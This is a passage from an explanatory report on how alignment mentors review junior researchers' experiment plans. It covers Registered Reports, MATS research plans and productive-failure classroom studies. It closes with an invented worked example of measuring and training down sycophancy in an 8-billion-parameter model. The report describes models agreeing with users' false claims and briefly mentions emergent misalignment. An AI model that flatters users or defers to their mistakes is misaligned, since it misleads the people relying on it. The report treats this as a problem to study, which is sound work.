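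It is less clear that this choice will remain a human skill. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that researchers interviewed for the November report still criticised the agents' research judgement. They attributed a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra to people, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra a few months later. One researcher had "no confidence" that their own advantage in ideas would last.

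Most mentees can't afford to run every experiment. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October at list prices. At that rate, the $15,000 monthly computing budget Anthropic gives each of its fellows would last about six days, with nothing left for training models. A mentor's forecasts are too unreliable to justify vetoing many half-hour experiments, but a mentee on a limited budget still has to decide which questions are worth the expensive runs.

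## Formal review before data collection: Registered Reports and student preregistration

Before an expensive run, a mentor may want more than a conversation about the plan. Psychologists often preregister a study, which means that before they see the data, they file a dated plan that they can't edit later. Some journals also review the plan before the researchers collect data, in a format called a Registered Report. Psychologists have compared Registered Reports with ordinary studies, so there is more evidence about this kind of plan review than about mentoring.

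### How a Registered Report works

In an ordinary study, researchers plan, collect data, submit a paper and respond to the reviewers. Evaluating What Works' *Pre-registration and Registered Reports*, a textbook chapter, shows that a Registered Report has the same stages in a different order:

1. The researchers submit their question, any preliminary evidence and the method they propose.
2. Reviewers judge whether the question is important and the method is good. They can ask for another control condition or a larger sample while this is still easy to change.
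3. If the plan passes, the journal accepts the paper in principle. It promises to publish whatever the result, as long as the researchers carry out the plan properly.
4. The researchers collect and analyse the data.
5. Reviewers check that the study followed the plan and that the conclusions fit the data, and the journal publishes the paper.

The promise in step 3 matters as much as the review. Journals prefer positive results, so a researcher with a negative one may leave it unpublished, or try different analyses until one gives a positive result, which is known as p-hacking. Researchers have less reason to do either when their place in the journal is already secure. At least 295 journals offered the format by 2021, according to a *Science* news story excerpted by the Association for Psychological Science.

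### Supported hypotheses: 44% against 96%

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the Registered Reports.

A short calculation shows why 96% is suspicious. Let π be the share of hypotheses that are true, power the chance that a study detects a true effect, and α the chance that it reports an effect that isn't there. The share of positive results is then

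π × power + (1 − π) × α

With the usual α of 5% and a power of 90%, a positive-result rate of 44% means that about 46% of the hypotheses were true. No proportion of true hypotheses gives a rate of 96%, because even if every hypothesis were true, only 90% of the studies would find the effect. Unless ordinary studies have more than 90% power, some negative results went unpublished or were turned into positive ones.

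Scheel and colleagues think that reduced publication bias and fewer false positives are a plausible part of the explanation for the lower rate of positive results in Registered Reports. But researchers may also choose the format for hypotheses they doubt, for example when they replicate someone else's study. The lower rate also doesn't show that reviewers' comments improved any study.

Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Preregistration in practice*, compared 193 psychology studies that were preregistered without journal review with 193 related studies that were not preregistered. Contrary to their expectations, the preregistered studies did not have a lower share of positive results. The contrast with Registered Reports could be due entirely to the promise to publish rather than to the reviewers, because editors normally see the results of a preregistered study before they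 decide whether to publish it.

### Ratings of quality

To assess quality more directly, Soderberg, Errington and colleagues (2021) asked 353 researchers to review two papers each, one from a set of 29 Registered Reports in psychology and neuroscience and the other from 57 comparison papers. The Registered Reports scored higher on all 19 criteria, and their lead was largest for the rigour of the methods and analysis, according to The Publication Plan's *Are registered reports living up to expectations* (2021). The two kinds of paper were about level on novelty and creativity, which is some reassurance that advance review doesn't lead to dull research.

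The study had many reviewers but only 29 Registered Reports, and nobody assigned papers to one format or the other. Careful research teams may be more willing to have their plans reviewed, and they would probably have written better papers anyway. The Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that registered reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021) describes the study as observational. The Center promotes the format, and several of the researchers worked there.

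Even a fair comparison of the two formats would not show a mentor the effect of criticism alone, because a Registered Report combines outside criticism with a fixed plan and a promise to publish, while a mentor usually offers only the criticism. To isolate the effect of criticism, researchers would have to give every team a fixed plan and the promise to publish, then send reviewers' comments to a random half.

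Nosek (2022), in *NSF Science of Science Proposal*, proposed a randomised trial of Registered Reports, which would at least address the problem that careful teams choose the format. O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, still saw relatively little evidence on whether the format works as intended. For a doctoral project, O'Mahony built a database that pairs Registered Reports with closely matched ordinary papers. Matching on topic or journal can remove some differences, but it is hard to match teams on how careful they are.

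### Undergraduates who preregistered a dissertation

The researchers in those studies were mostly past the mentee stage, but Pownall, Pennington and colleagues (2023) studied beginners in *Evaluating the Pedagogical Effectiveness of Study Preregistration in the Undergraduate Dissertation*. They surveyed 89 UK psychology students before and after their final-year dissertations; 52 preregistered their projects and 37 did not.

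| Outcome | Students who preregistered | Students who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Attitudes to statistics (four scales) | No significant change | No significant change |
| Acceptance of 11 questionable practices, such as selective reporting | No significant change | No significant change |
| Confidence in understanding 12 research terms, such as "p-hacking" (1 to 7) | Rose from 4.40 to 5.17 | Rose from 4.30 to 4.60 |

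The one clear difference was in confidence, and it was modest. It was statistically significant (p = 0.034), but the study plan also included a stricter measure, the Bayes factor, which is how many times better the data fit a real effect than no effect. Pownall and colleagues had decided that a value above 6 would count as evidence for an effect and a value below 0.17 as evidence against one. The value for confidence was 1.75, which met neither threshold.

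None of the other comparisons between the groups fell below 0.17 either, so the study doesn't show that preregistration leaves attitudes unchanged. Pownall and colleagues write that the value for the questionable practices, 0.21, supports the absence of an effect, although it misses their own threshold. Their study was a Registered Report, so even experienced researchers with a reviewed plan can slightly relax a threshold when they write up the result.

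The researchers had hoped for 200 students, and with 89 they could reliably detect only medium to large effects. Before starting their projects, the students who later preregistered also reported more motivation to do so than the other students (3.46 against 2.70 on a five-point scale) and more opportunity (4.32 against 3.24). Some of them attended universities that build preregistration into the degree and may teach the same terms in other classes.

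The bigger limitation for a mentor is that the study measured students' confidence about terms rather than their skill in designing experiments, and didn't compare the quality of their designs. It also didn't measure how much criticism supervisors gave each plan, so it is better evidence about writing a plan down than about having someone question it.

In 29 comments, students said that preregistration made the research process clearer, and in 12 they said that it encouraged thorough or thoughtful work. But in 20 comments they called it time-consuming, in 16 they complained that it lacked flexibility, and in 15 they saw little room to update the plan as they learned. One student wrote that sometimes "you're not educated enough to make a proper judgement before seeing the data".

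That objection also applies to mentees, who know least about a project when they write the plan. A good reviewer can supply some of the missing knowledge, and 22 comments named training as something students needed. But a mentee who has to defend an early plan for ten weeks may learn less than one who can improve it.

### Preregistration in machine learning

Machine learning researchers have tried the format on a small scale. They ran a trial in computer vision in 2019, then held a workshop in December 2020 at NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences. According to NeurIPS's *The pre-registration experiment*, researchers submitted papers without experimental results and ran the experiments only after acceptance. Reviewers had to judge the argument for the idea and the design of the experiment because there were no scores to compare.

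The organisers of the *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* (Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues, 2020) wanted to change what the field rewards. Researchers usually get credit for beating the best score on a benchmark, so they leave out the ideas that failed, and other groups waste time on the same failures. One of the workshop's papers is about which examples to label first when a model will help select the rest, a choice that researchers could easily overlook.

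A second workshop followed in 2021. NeurIPS's *The pre-registration workshop* calls the first a success and mentions requests to repeat it. The requests show interest, but the announcement gives no figures on how often reviewers improved a plan or how the experiments turned out. There is little sign that machine learning conferences widely adopted the format afterwards.

Formal review before data collection probably suits most machine learning experiments less well than psychology studies, partly because of time. A psychologist may need months to recruit participants, so a few more months for review are tolerable. Many machine learning experiments finish overnight, and a formal review would take far longer than the run. A researcher could also easily run a small experiment in secret before submitting the plan for it, and reviewers would have trouble noticing. Long training runs are a better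 fit because they are too expensive to try in secret or repeat.

### Graded research plans at MATS

MATS comes closest to a formal requirement in alignment mentoring. In the winter of 2023–24, MATS required all of its fellows to submit a Research Plan halfway through the ten-week research phase. Ten former fellows graded the plans out of 100:

| Part of the plan | Points available | Median score |
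|---|---|---|
| Threat model: the danger from AI that motivates the work | 20 | 15 |
| Theory of change: how the research would reduce that danger | 40 | 32 |
| Planned activities and outputs | 40 | 32 |

The median total was 76. Most of the points were for the connection to safety, which Google DeepMind's sparse autoencoder work lacked in 2024. A grader could mention a missing control condition or an unfair baseline under planned activities, but none of the three headings is specifically about experimental design.

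MATS also wanted the plans to give fellows practice in research strategy and material for a grant application. Many fellows reused parts of their plans to apply to the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports AI safety work. MATS also considered the grades when deciding who could stay for an extension, and it still has a similar system. In January 2026, it told applicants that extension decisions depend on a mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the programme's milestones, which have usually included a project proposal or research plan.

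This is very different from a Registered Report, because the plan comes after many of the experiments and a low grade doesn't stop the next experiment. MATS acknowledges that fellows can be reluctant to tell mentors about problems, because mentors help decide whether fellows progress. A fellow who expects a grade may leave doubts out of the plan for a similar reason, though a reviewer needs to see those doubts most. Weekly meetings with a research manager provide a less formal check, but 40% of mentors with a research manager thought the manager could use more research experience.

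MATS later examined whether the grades predict mentors' evaluations or publications. Its analysis, *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* (SRP and FRP are two versions of the research plan), covers three later cohorts, with 72 to 100 fellows in each comparison. The rank correlation between plan grades and mentors' evaluations was 0.23 in the first cohort, 0.11 in the second and 0.06 in the third. The correlations with publications were all between −0.04 and 0.08.

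These numbers are low but imprecise. With so few fellows, each number has a margin of error of roughly ±0.2, so the apparent decline could be chance. The third cohort took part in early 2026 and MATS (2026) produced the analysis that May, so it was too early to judge that cohort by its publications. Mentors' evaluations are also an imperfect measure. Their ratings of separate qualities mostly rise and fall together, which suggests that each mentor is largely reporting one overall impression.

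The correlations also can't show whether the plans helped, because every fellow had to write one and there is no comparison group without a plan. If writing a plan improved everyone's work equally, the correlation with later success could still be zero. MATS recommends keeping the plans because they make fellows think a project through, but advises against treating the grades as a substitute for a mentor's evaluation.

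### When the plan has to change

A fixed plan suits testing a clear hypothesis better than exploration. One student in the dissertation study concluded that an interesting idea that comes up halfway through a project should probably stay out of the paper. If the team that discovered emergent misalignment had followed that rule, it would have ignored the model's strange rating of its own alignment.

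Preregistration is meant to let readers distinguish planned analyses from ideas that came from the data, and researchers can report both if they label them. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) accept that following the plan is not always possible or even desirable, but they are concerned about undisclosed changes, which a reader can find only by checking the original plan. Pownall and colleagues, for example, planned to measure motivation on an 11-point scale, built the survey with a 5-point one by mistake, and disclosed the error in their paper.

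Researchers often depart from their plans. *Selective hypothesis reporting in psychology* compared 459 preregistrations with the papers that followed. About 52% of the studies left out a registered hypothesis, 57% added a new one, and 18% changed the direction of a prediction. Some of these changes may have been sensible. A dated plan only helps if someone compares it with the finished paper, and a mentor is well placed to do that, with only a few plans to remember.

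For the sycophancy experiment, a page in a shared document with a dated list of changes would be enough. Suppose the mentee finds halfway through that the automatic grader counts agreeing with a correct user as flattery. The mentee should fix the grader, record the date and reason, and report the scores from both versions. If the outputs also suggest that the model flatters people more when they mention their job, the mentee can follow this up at once, but should label it exploratory and test it on new conversations before claiming it.

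Just as a journal agrees to publish a Registered Report whatever the result, a mentor can also promise the mentee before the run that a carefully run experiment with a negative result will count as good work, including in any recommendation for an extension. This takes no time, and it gives the mentee less reason to keep changing the analysis until flattery appears to fall.

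## Early critique or productive failure: Kapur's classroom experiments

Formal review may improve one experiment, but a fellowship should also leave the mentee able to design the next one alone. Many mentors believe that criticism before a run teaches this better than correction afterwards. Before the run, the mentee still remembers why they made each choice, but three weeks later they may only be able to guess. If the sycophancy plan has no control copy, for example, a mentor who asks why before the run may learn that the mentee thought a before-and-after comparison was enough.

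Early criticism also keeps luck from affecting how a plan is judged, because the mentor and mentee have no result to look at and must discuss the design itself. If an idea has a 30% chance of working, even a flawless test of it will end in failure 70% of the time, and a mentee who judges the design by the result will then think they planned badly. A lucky result can mislead even more. If a plan without a control produces a 12-point drop in flattery, the mentee may conclude that controls are unnecessary.

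The mentee also has less to defend when the plan is still a draft. Adding a control then takes one sentence, but once the mentee has spent a week preparing conversations, accepting the same criticism may mean admitting that the result is unusable.

Some of this matters less when runs are short. If the result arrives in half an hour, the mentee still remembers the reasoning and has invested little, though luck can still mislead them.

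The rival view is that people learn from their own failures, and that a warning means little to someone who has never made the mistake. Manu Kapur, a learning scientist at ETH Zurich, ran the best-known experiments behind this view, in which he gave pupils problems they couldn't yet solve.

### Three strikers with the same average

Kapur and Roll's *Productive Failure* describes a study that Kapur published in 2012. In it, 133 ninth-grade mathematics pupils at a public school in Singapore spent four 50-minute periods on standard deviation, a measure of how far numbers typically lie from their average. None had studied it before. The pupils were in two groups, and the same teacher taught both.

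One group of pupils began by trying to invent a formula that showed which of three football strikers had scored most consistently over 20 seasons. They worked for 40 minutes without guidance. The teacher then compared their solutions with each other and explained the standard one. The other group started with worked examples and practice, and got the striker problem only after learning the formula.

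The task gives the goals for every season, which makes it possible to check how some natural attempts turn out:

| Striker | Average goals | Best season minus worst | Average change between seasons | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arwen | 14 | 10 | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| Backhand | 14 | 10 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Right | 14 | 10 | 4.8 | 3.4 |

Kapur deliberately kept the averages and ranges equal, so a pupil who compares either one finds a three-way tie. Averaging the changes from one season to the next makes Backhand the winner, and he is also the most consistent by standard deviation. But this method makes Arwen look almost as erratic as Right, because Arwen alternated between better and worse seasons. Sorting each player's seasons from lowest to highest before applying the method produces another three-way tie. A pupil who has tried this method has a reason to care that standard deviation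 measures distances from the average and ignores the order of the seasons.

The groups came up with about six solutions each, and none was correct. On a test the next day, the pupils who had struggled first were no worse at calculating standard deviations. They did significantly better on questions about why the formula works, and on transfer problems about a method they had not been taught, normalisation, which compares scores from different scales. Pupils whose groups produced more solutions also learned more, though this may simply be because stronger pupils do both.

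*Classroom-based Experiments in Productive Failure* (Kapur and Bielaczyc, 2011) reports scores from three smaller studies of the same topic at boys' schools in Singapore. In each study, one class tried to solve the problem before the lesson and another did something else.

| What the other class did | Pupils in the study | Calculation, out of 10 (problem first / other class) | Conceptual insight, out of 10 (problem first / other class) |
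|---|---|---|---|
| Had the lesson first | 74 | 8.70 / 8.69 | 6.12 / 3.01 |
| Evaluated other pupils' solutions before the lesson | 54 | 9.60 / 9.43 | 4.77 / 3.44 |

In the third study, with 57 pupils, the teacher told the other class about ten important features of standard deviation, such as why the deviations have to be made positive. The class that had struggled first still did significantly better on questions testing conceptual insight, but not on any other kind.

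Each of these studies compared only two classes, so much of the difference could be because one class happened to be keener. *Productive Failure in Learning Math* reports two randomised studies, which are less open to this objection. Both groups ended up with good procedural knowledge, but the learners who had tried problems first did better on concepts and transfer.

### The meta-analysis of 166 comparisons

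In 2021, Kapur and Tanmay Sinha published a meta-analysis that pools 53 studies with 166 comparisons and, as Kapur and Roll report, more than 12,000 participants. On conceptual understanding and transfer, learners who tried problems first scored 0.36 standard deviations higher than the other group (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.51). If scores follow bell curves, a random learner from the problem-first group would outscore a random learner from the other group about 60% of the time. For procedural knowledge, the difference was −0.03, which is practically zero.

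The advantage rose to as much as 0.58 in studies that closely followed Kapur's design principles, such as building the lesson on learners' own attempts. Kapur and Roll describe this as about three times the effect of a good teacher over a year. That comparison overstates the advantage, because a test on one recently taught topic usually shows larger effects than a broad end-of-year exam. The studies that followed the principles closely were also mostly classroom studies that assigned whole classes, and their two groups often differed in more than the order of teaching.

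One estimate of the effect in the meta-analysis is 0.87 after correction for unpublished studies, which is odd because such corrections normally shrink an effect. The method uses only the statistically significant results, so 0.36 is the safer figure. Few experiments were available to pool until recently. Darabi, Arrington and Sayilir (2018), in *Learning from failure*, searched a decade of publications and found only 12 experimental studies with usable statistics.

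Sinha and Kapur (2019), in *When Productive Failure Fails*, looked at when the design doesn't work. They found 60 comparisons with instruction-first teaching. Learners who tried problems first did better in 36 of them and worse in seven, and in the other 17 there was no significant difference. Their counts can be split by whether the lesson built on the learners' own solutions:

| Lesson built on learners' solutions | Problem first was better | No significant difference | Instruction first was better |
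|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 23 | 6 | 0 |
| No | 13 | 11 | 7 |

Trying problems first was better in 79% of the comparisons where the lesson built on learners' attempts, and in 42% of the others. The studies were not randomly assigned to these two groups, and Kapur was assessing his own design. Still, the difference is large, and it is encouraging for mentors because criticising a mentee's own draft also builds on an attempt.

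### Learning to design a fair experiment

Some researchers think teachers should show beginners explicitly what to do rather than start them with problems. According to cognitive load theory, people can hold only a little new information in mind at once, so a beginner who is searching for a solution has little capacity left for learning. Kapur and Bielaczyc also summarise objections that beginners may remember their errors, get too little practice and lose motivation.

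One of the critics' best-known studies concerns changing only one factor at a time to avoid confounds, a skill every mentee needs. Klahr and Nigam reported in 2004 that students who were explicitly taught this rule designed and judged experiments better than students who had to discover it. But the second group received no teaching afterwards, which productive failure always includes. The study is therefore much stronger evidence against leaving a mentee alone than against letting a mentee try first.

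Kapur and Roll acknowledge that studies have not found their design to be as effective for domain-general skills, which apply across many subjects. The evidence is thin, since only two of the 95 comparisons that Sinha and Kapur reviewed in 2019 were about such a skill. But the limit matters here because much of what a mentor teaches in a plan review is domain-general, including how to use control conditions and look for confounds.

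*When failure fails to be productive* (Nachtigall, Serova and Rummel, 2020) describes the nearest classroom equivalent of a plan review. In its first study, 212 German tenth-graders learned how to design an experiment. In some classes, small groups began by drafting a study to test whether group work or computers would improve maths lessons. After 45 minutes, an instructor went through four typical flaws and compared them with a sound design. The other classes heard this criticism first and worked on the design afterwards.

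The drafts had flaws that a mentor would recognise. About 82% of the designs changed more than one thing at a time, and 64% had no control group. On a test an hour after the lesson, pupils who had drafted first scored 10.97 out of 25, while those who had heard the criticism first scored 13.88, about 0.6 standard deviations higher.

In the second study, 152 pupils considered whether a correlation between violent media and aggression could show that one causes the other. Of the groups that tried this before the lesson, 93% wrongly thought it could. Test scores afterwards were similar, at 9.61 out of 21 for pupils who had tried first and 10.07 for those who had been taught first.

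Nachtigall and colleagues suspect that the pupils who drafted first didn't realise they had failed. In the first study, these pupils rated their competence at 3.53 out of 5 after drafting, higher than the other pupils did after the lesson. Their rating fell to 3.02 once they had heard the criticism. A pupil who gets a three-way tie in the striker problem knows that something is wrong, but a flawed design on paper gives no such signal. The instructor also discussed typical flaws instead of marking each group's draft, so a mentor who goes through the mentee's own draft might get better results.

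This problem is a better argument for having mentees run experiments early than the striker study is. A quick run can reveal some failures that the written plan doesn't show, such as two conditions that both score zero. But it won't reveal a missing control, so the mentee needs a critic to catch flaws of that kind whether or not the experiment has run.

A newer study is more favourable to trying first. Saba, Kapur and Roll (2025), in *Learning about multivariable causality with interactive simulations*, used a simulation of a spreading virus to teach 71 undergraduates how to work out the joint effects of several variables. Students who had the lesson first did better initially. By the end of the virus tasks the groups did not differ significantly, and in a later simulation of predators and prey, those who had explored before the lesson used better strategies and reasoned better. *When Failure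 Prevails*, a conference poster from April 2026, reports a similar pattern for standard deviation. The two groups did equally well on the concepts they had been taught, but those who had explored first did better on questions that required inference.

If these results hold up, a mentor who judges a teaching method by the mentee's plan at the next weekly meeting could choose the wrong method. Explaining the right control may produce a better plan this week, but letting the mentee try first may help more with a different project next year. The study of undergraduates was small, though, and two of its three researchers have long worked on productive failure.

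### When the correction arrives

Kapur deliberately delays feedback, unlike mentors who favour early critique. Delay doesn't seem to help by itself. Loibl, Tillema and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of contrasting cases during problem solving*, found that delaying instruction did not increase conceptual understanding. Students who had the lesson first produced fewer but better solutions.

Immediate help doesn't seem to ruin the attempt either. *From problem-solving to sensemaking* (2021), a meta-analysis of 118 comparisons, included learners who received guidance while they worked on a problem. After the lesson, they did about as well as learners who had worked without guidance. The difference was 0.08 standard deviations, with a 99% probability that the true difference was below 0.2. So answering a mentee's question on Slack while they are drafting probably won't spoil the exercise.

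The content of the correction matters too. *A Framework for Learning From Erroneous Examples and Meta-Analysis of Empirical Research* (2025) pools studies of people learning from examples that contain errors. Participants learned more when someone explained the error or prompted them to explain it than when they got no explanation. If the same is true of plan reviews, writing "add a control" in the margin will teach less than asking what else could have lowered the flattery score.

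The productive failure experiments don't show how long a mentor can wait to critique a plan. Learners in them usually got the lesson within hours or days of their attempt, but a mentee whose mistake is found after a three-week project may have forgotten the reasoning behind it.

### The draft as an attempt

In Kapur's experiments, "failure" meant not finding the standard solution on paper. Pupils worked for 40 minutes before a teacher compared their attempts with a better solution, whereas a researcher with a flawed plan might spend weeks on a study before learning that it was useless.

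A mentee who drafts a plan alone and then takes it to a mentor goes through much the same steps as a student in Kapur's productive-failure condition, so early critique is compatible with productive failure as long as the mentee makes a real attempt first. The striker study supports criticising a draft plan more than running one, but no group in it ran a flawed plan, so it doesn't show that doing so teaches less.

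A mentor who dictates the plan takes away the junior researcher's chance to attempt one. This can easily happen in a fellowship where mentors pitch the projects and already know which measure and controls they would use. Kapur and Bielaczyc's second study tested a similar situation. The comparison class received seven solutions by other pupils, rewritten as clear worked examples, and spent two lessons judging and ranking them with the teacher's help. It still scored lower than the class that had invented its own solutions, both on conceptual insight and on a near-transfer question (5.08 against 7.50).

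That result may not hold everywhere. In *From problem-solving to sensemaking*, the average advantage of attempting a problem over other kinds of preparation was 0.22 standard deviations, with a confidence interval that included zero (−0.06 to 0.51). A mentee who carefully compares two existing plans may learn nearly as much as one who writes a new plan.

The mentor can choose the question and still leave the design to the mentee. For the sycophancy project, the mentor might ask for two ways to measure honesty and a comparison for each, without first describing their own design. It is less clear whether asking for more designs would help. In Nachtigall and colleagues' first study, pupils' learning correlated more strongly with the quality of their group's best design (0.33) than with the number of designs (0.11).

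A mentee doesn't have to struggle with everything. Kapur and Roll recommend productive failure for three to five important ideas a semester, and it has shown no advantage for learning procedures. The mentor should simply explain a procedure such as starting a job on a shared computer. Given the results with the German pupils, someone who has never heard of a control condition may also need a short lesson before drafting. The mentor can save the unaided attempt for a conceptual question, such as how to tell an honest model from one that merely contradicts people.

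### No direct test with researchers

It is plausible that criticising researchers' plans early teaches them more than correcting their work later, but no published experiment appears to have compared the two. The participants in the studies above were mostly school pupils or undergraduates, and their teachers knew the right answer. An alignment mentor may not know it, and may confidently give bad advice.

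A fellowship could run the test by randomly assigning mentees to receive criticism either before each run or straight after it. Some months later, all the mentees would review an unfamiliar plan with known flaws, and the researchers would count how many flaws each mentee found. If the true difference were 0.36 standard deviations, the trial would need about 120 mentees in each group, or about three MATS cohorts in total, for an 80% chance of detecting it. Mentors would also have to be willing to let half of their mentees start runs with flaws the mentors had already noticed.

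## One invented plan reviewed from draft to first run

The plan, the mentee, the mentor and every number without a named source are invented. This second mentee has the same idea as the mentee with the 2,000 conversations, but on a larger scale. The mentee plans to fine-tune an open model with 8 billion parameters on 5,000 examples of an assistant politely disagreeing with a user. A large commercial model will write the examples. The mentee will then run a benchmark that counts how often the fine-tuned model agrees with users who are wrong, and the same commercial model will grade the answers. Before fine-tuning, the model agrees with these users 60% of the time, and telling it to correct mistakes barely lowered that figure. If the figure falls after fine-tuning, the mentee will claim that the model has become more honest under pressure.

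The example stays close to a real experiment. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026), Ma, Zou and colleagues trained four small models to keep their answers when users pushed back. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B gave in far more often than the other 8-billion-parameter model, so it is the closer match to the mentee's model.

### The review meeting

The mentor asks for a prediction before giving any opinion of the plan. The mentee writes that agreement with mistaken users will fall to 40%, with an 80% chance of a drop of at least 10 points. The mentor then asks about the claim, the comparison, the grading, and finally the first test. Designing controls makes little sense while the mentee may still replace the measurement, and they can't choose a first test until they know what the plan contains.

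"What would this benchmark give a model that disagreed with everybody?" the mentor asks.

The mentee sees a flaw that the smaller plan also had, which is that a model could score a perfect 0% while telling users that Paris is not the capital of France.

They decide to put the same questions to the model with correct users as well, and to subtract:

gap = agreement with correct users − agreement with mistaken users

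A model that always agrees or always disagrees has a gap of 0. A model that can tell the two kinds of user apart perfectly has a gap of 100 points. Sinha (2026), in *SycoBench-600*, calls this ability correction selectivity, and found in tests of seven assistants that a model willing to change its answer doesn't necessarily have it.

The mentee thinks the gap will grow, because every user in the training examples is wrong and the model will learn to spot mistakes. The mentor says the model might just as easily learn that users are always wrong. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) supports this worry with evidence from the opposite case. A model trained on arithmetic problems in which the assistant confirmed a user's correct answer learned to confirm wrong answers too.

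Ma and colleagues measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when a user merely objected, and how often it corrected a wrong answer after seeing a note with the evidence. On a set of true-or-false claims, training Llama 3.1 8B to resist pressure cut the first rate by 32.9 points, but it also cut the second by 53.7 points, or 48.9 when the user presented the evidence as their own view. On questions about little-known people and places, the same training reduced yielding by 41.9 points and made the model better at using evidence. So the mentee's hope isn't foolish, but the original benchmark couldn't have distinguished between these two outcomes. After the same training, Qwen3-8B, the other model of that size, gave in more often on all four datasets.

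The word "honest" is also a problem because it suggests that the model knows the truth and says something else to please the user. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, told four commercial models that only an independent grader would see their answers. The models followed the user's false belief about as often as when they expected the user to read the reply. This suggests that they gave the user's opinion too much weight as evidence, and there was little sign that they were trying to please anyone. The mentee agrees to drop "honest" and claim only that the model gets better at telling correct users from mistaken ones.

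The mentor points out that the draft has no control fine-tune. The mentee doubts that training on ordinary conversations would change how often a model agrees with people. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that it can. One training stage raised a 7-billion-parameter model's rate of giving in to users from 12% to 32%, although the data contained no obvious examples of giving in. Much of the effect depended on which models had written the data. Plain supervised fine-tuning, which the mentee plans to use, had less than half the effect.

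Politeness could matter too. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models to sound warmer, and the models' error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. The control copy should therefore train on conversations from the same commercial model that are equally polite but contain no disagreement.

The last flaw is that one model both writes the training data and grades the answers. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had large models write training data for small ones and then judge the results. When GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 were the two judges, each gave the small model trained on its own data a win rate 18% to 37% above the average of the two judges. With GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 there was almost no such bias. The bias was strongest on subjective questions, and whether an answer agrees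 with the user is a fairly objective one, so the flaw might have had little effect on the mentee's results. The mentee still switches to a grader from another company, because the change takes only a few minutes.

### Two hours of labelling before a day of fine-tuning

The plan now has two uncertain parts. Checking the new grader against human labels will take 2 hours, and the mentee estimates a 70% chance that the grader is good enough. Fine-tuning will take 24 hours, mostly for producing and checking the examples, and has a 60% chance of working. To apply the ordering rule, the mentee compares the chance of failure per hour, which is 0.3/2 = 0.15 for the grader and 0.4/24 ≈ 0.017 for the fine-tuning. The grader's figure is nine times higher, so the grader check goes first. This order takes 2 + 0.7 × 24 = 18.8 hours on average, compared with 24 + 0.6 × 2 = 25.2 hours if fine-tuning goes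 first.

The mentee still wonders whether the check is necessary, since a few wrong grades should average out. They don't. If a grader recognises a share s of the answers that agree with the user, and a share t of those that don't, then

measured gap = (s + t − 1) × true gap

*PersistBench* (2026) gives realistic figures for a grader of sycophantic replies. On 50 replies with human labels, the grader flagged 25 of the 31 bad ones and 5 of the 19 acceptable ones, so s is 0.81, t is 0.74 and the multiplier is 0.54. A true gap of 35 points would be measured as about 19, and a real improvement of 10 points as about 5.

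People also disagree with each other about such replies. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) had four annotators label 48 responses without seeing their grader's verdicts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the grader's agreement with the majority was 0.70, and the annotators' average agreement with each other was 0.63. The mentee therefore asks a colleague to label the same 100 answers independently, and requires the plan's grader to match at least 95 of the labels the two of them settle on. If it fails, the mentee will switch to multiple-choice questions, which a few lines of code can mark.

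The grader matches 97 of the 100 labels, so the project goes on.

### The mentor's objection to the small run

The mentee now suggests training on 500 examples before producing all 5,000. The mentor objects that 500 is far too few to change the behavior of a model this size, so seeing no change would teach them nothing and they might as well do the full run. When asked for a number, the mentor predicts that neither agreement rate will move by more than 5 points.

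It is reasonable to worry that a failure would be uninformative, but the mentee has read the appendix of the paper by Ma and colleagues, who used only 336 pairs of good and bad answers to train Llama 3.1 8B to resist pressure. When they ran supervised fine-tuning on just the good answers, the rate at which the model yielded to pressure still fell by about 30 points or more on two of the four datasets. The mentor drops the objection, since the small run and its control will take only six hours in total.

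For the test, the mentee picks 400 factual questions that the untrained model answers correctly when no user offers an opinion. Before the run, the mentee writes down that the gap must be at least 10 points larger in the trained copy than in the control copy, and gives this a 65% chance.

| | Before training | Control copy | Copy trained to disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with mistaken users | 60% | 58% | 30% |
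| Agrees with correct users | 95% | 94% | 60% |
| Gap | 35 points | 36 points | 30 points |
| Correct when no user offers an opinion | 100% (by selection) | 98% | 97% |

The mentor was wrong. Five hundred examples moved one rate by 30 points and the other by 35.

The mentee's first prediction held by a comfortable margin, and under the original plan the paper would report that sycophancy had halved. But the gap fell from 35 points to 30. The trained copy still gets 97% of the answers right when nobody offers an opinion, yet it rejects those same correct answers 40% of the time when a user suggests them. It disagrees with users more often, but there is no sign that it has become better at telling when they are right.

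On 400 questions of each kind, the difference from the control copy is −6 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −14 to 2. The mentee can't be sure that discernment got worse, but a gain of 10 points is very unlikely.

Whether the trained copy is more useful depends on how often users are wrong. If half of them are, the untrained model responds correctly 67.5% of the time and the trained copy 65%. The trained copy does better only if more than about 54% of users are wrong, and on the original benchmark all of them are. Its objections are also a much less reliable sign that the user is wrong. With half of users wrong, the untrained model's objections were justified 89% of the time, compared with 64% after training.

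The mentor then notices a weakness in the gap itself. A model could widen it just by becoming harder to persuade, without getting any better at judging who is right. Psychologists separate the two with a measure called d′:

d′ = z(agreement with correct users) − z(agreement with mistaken users)

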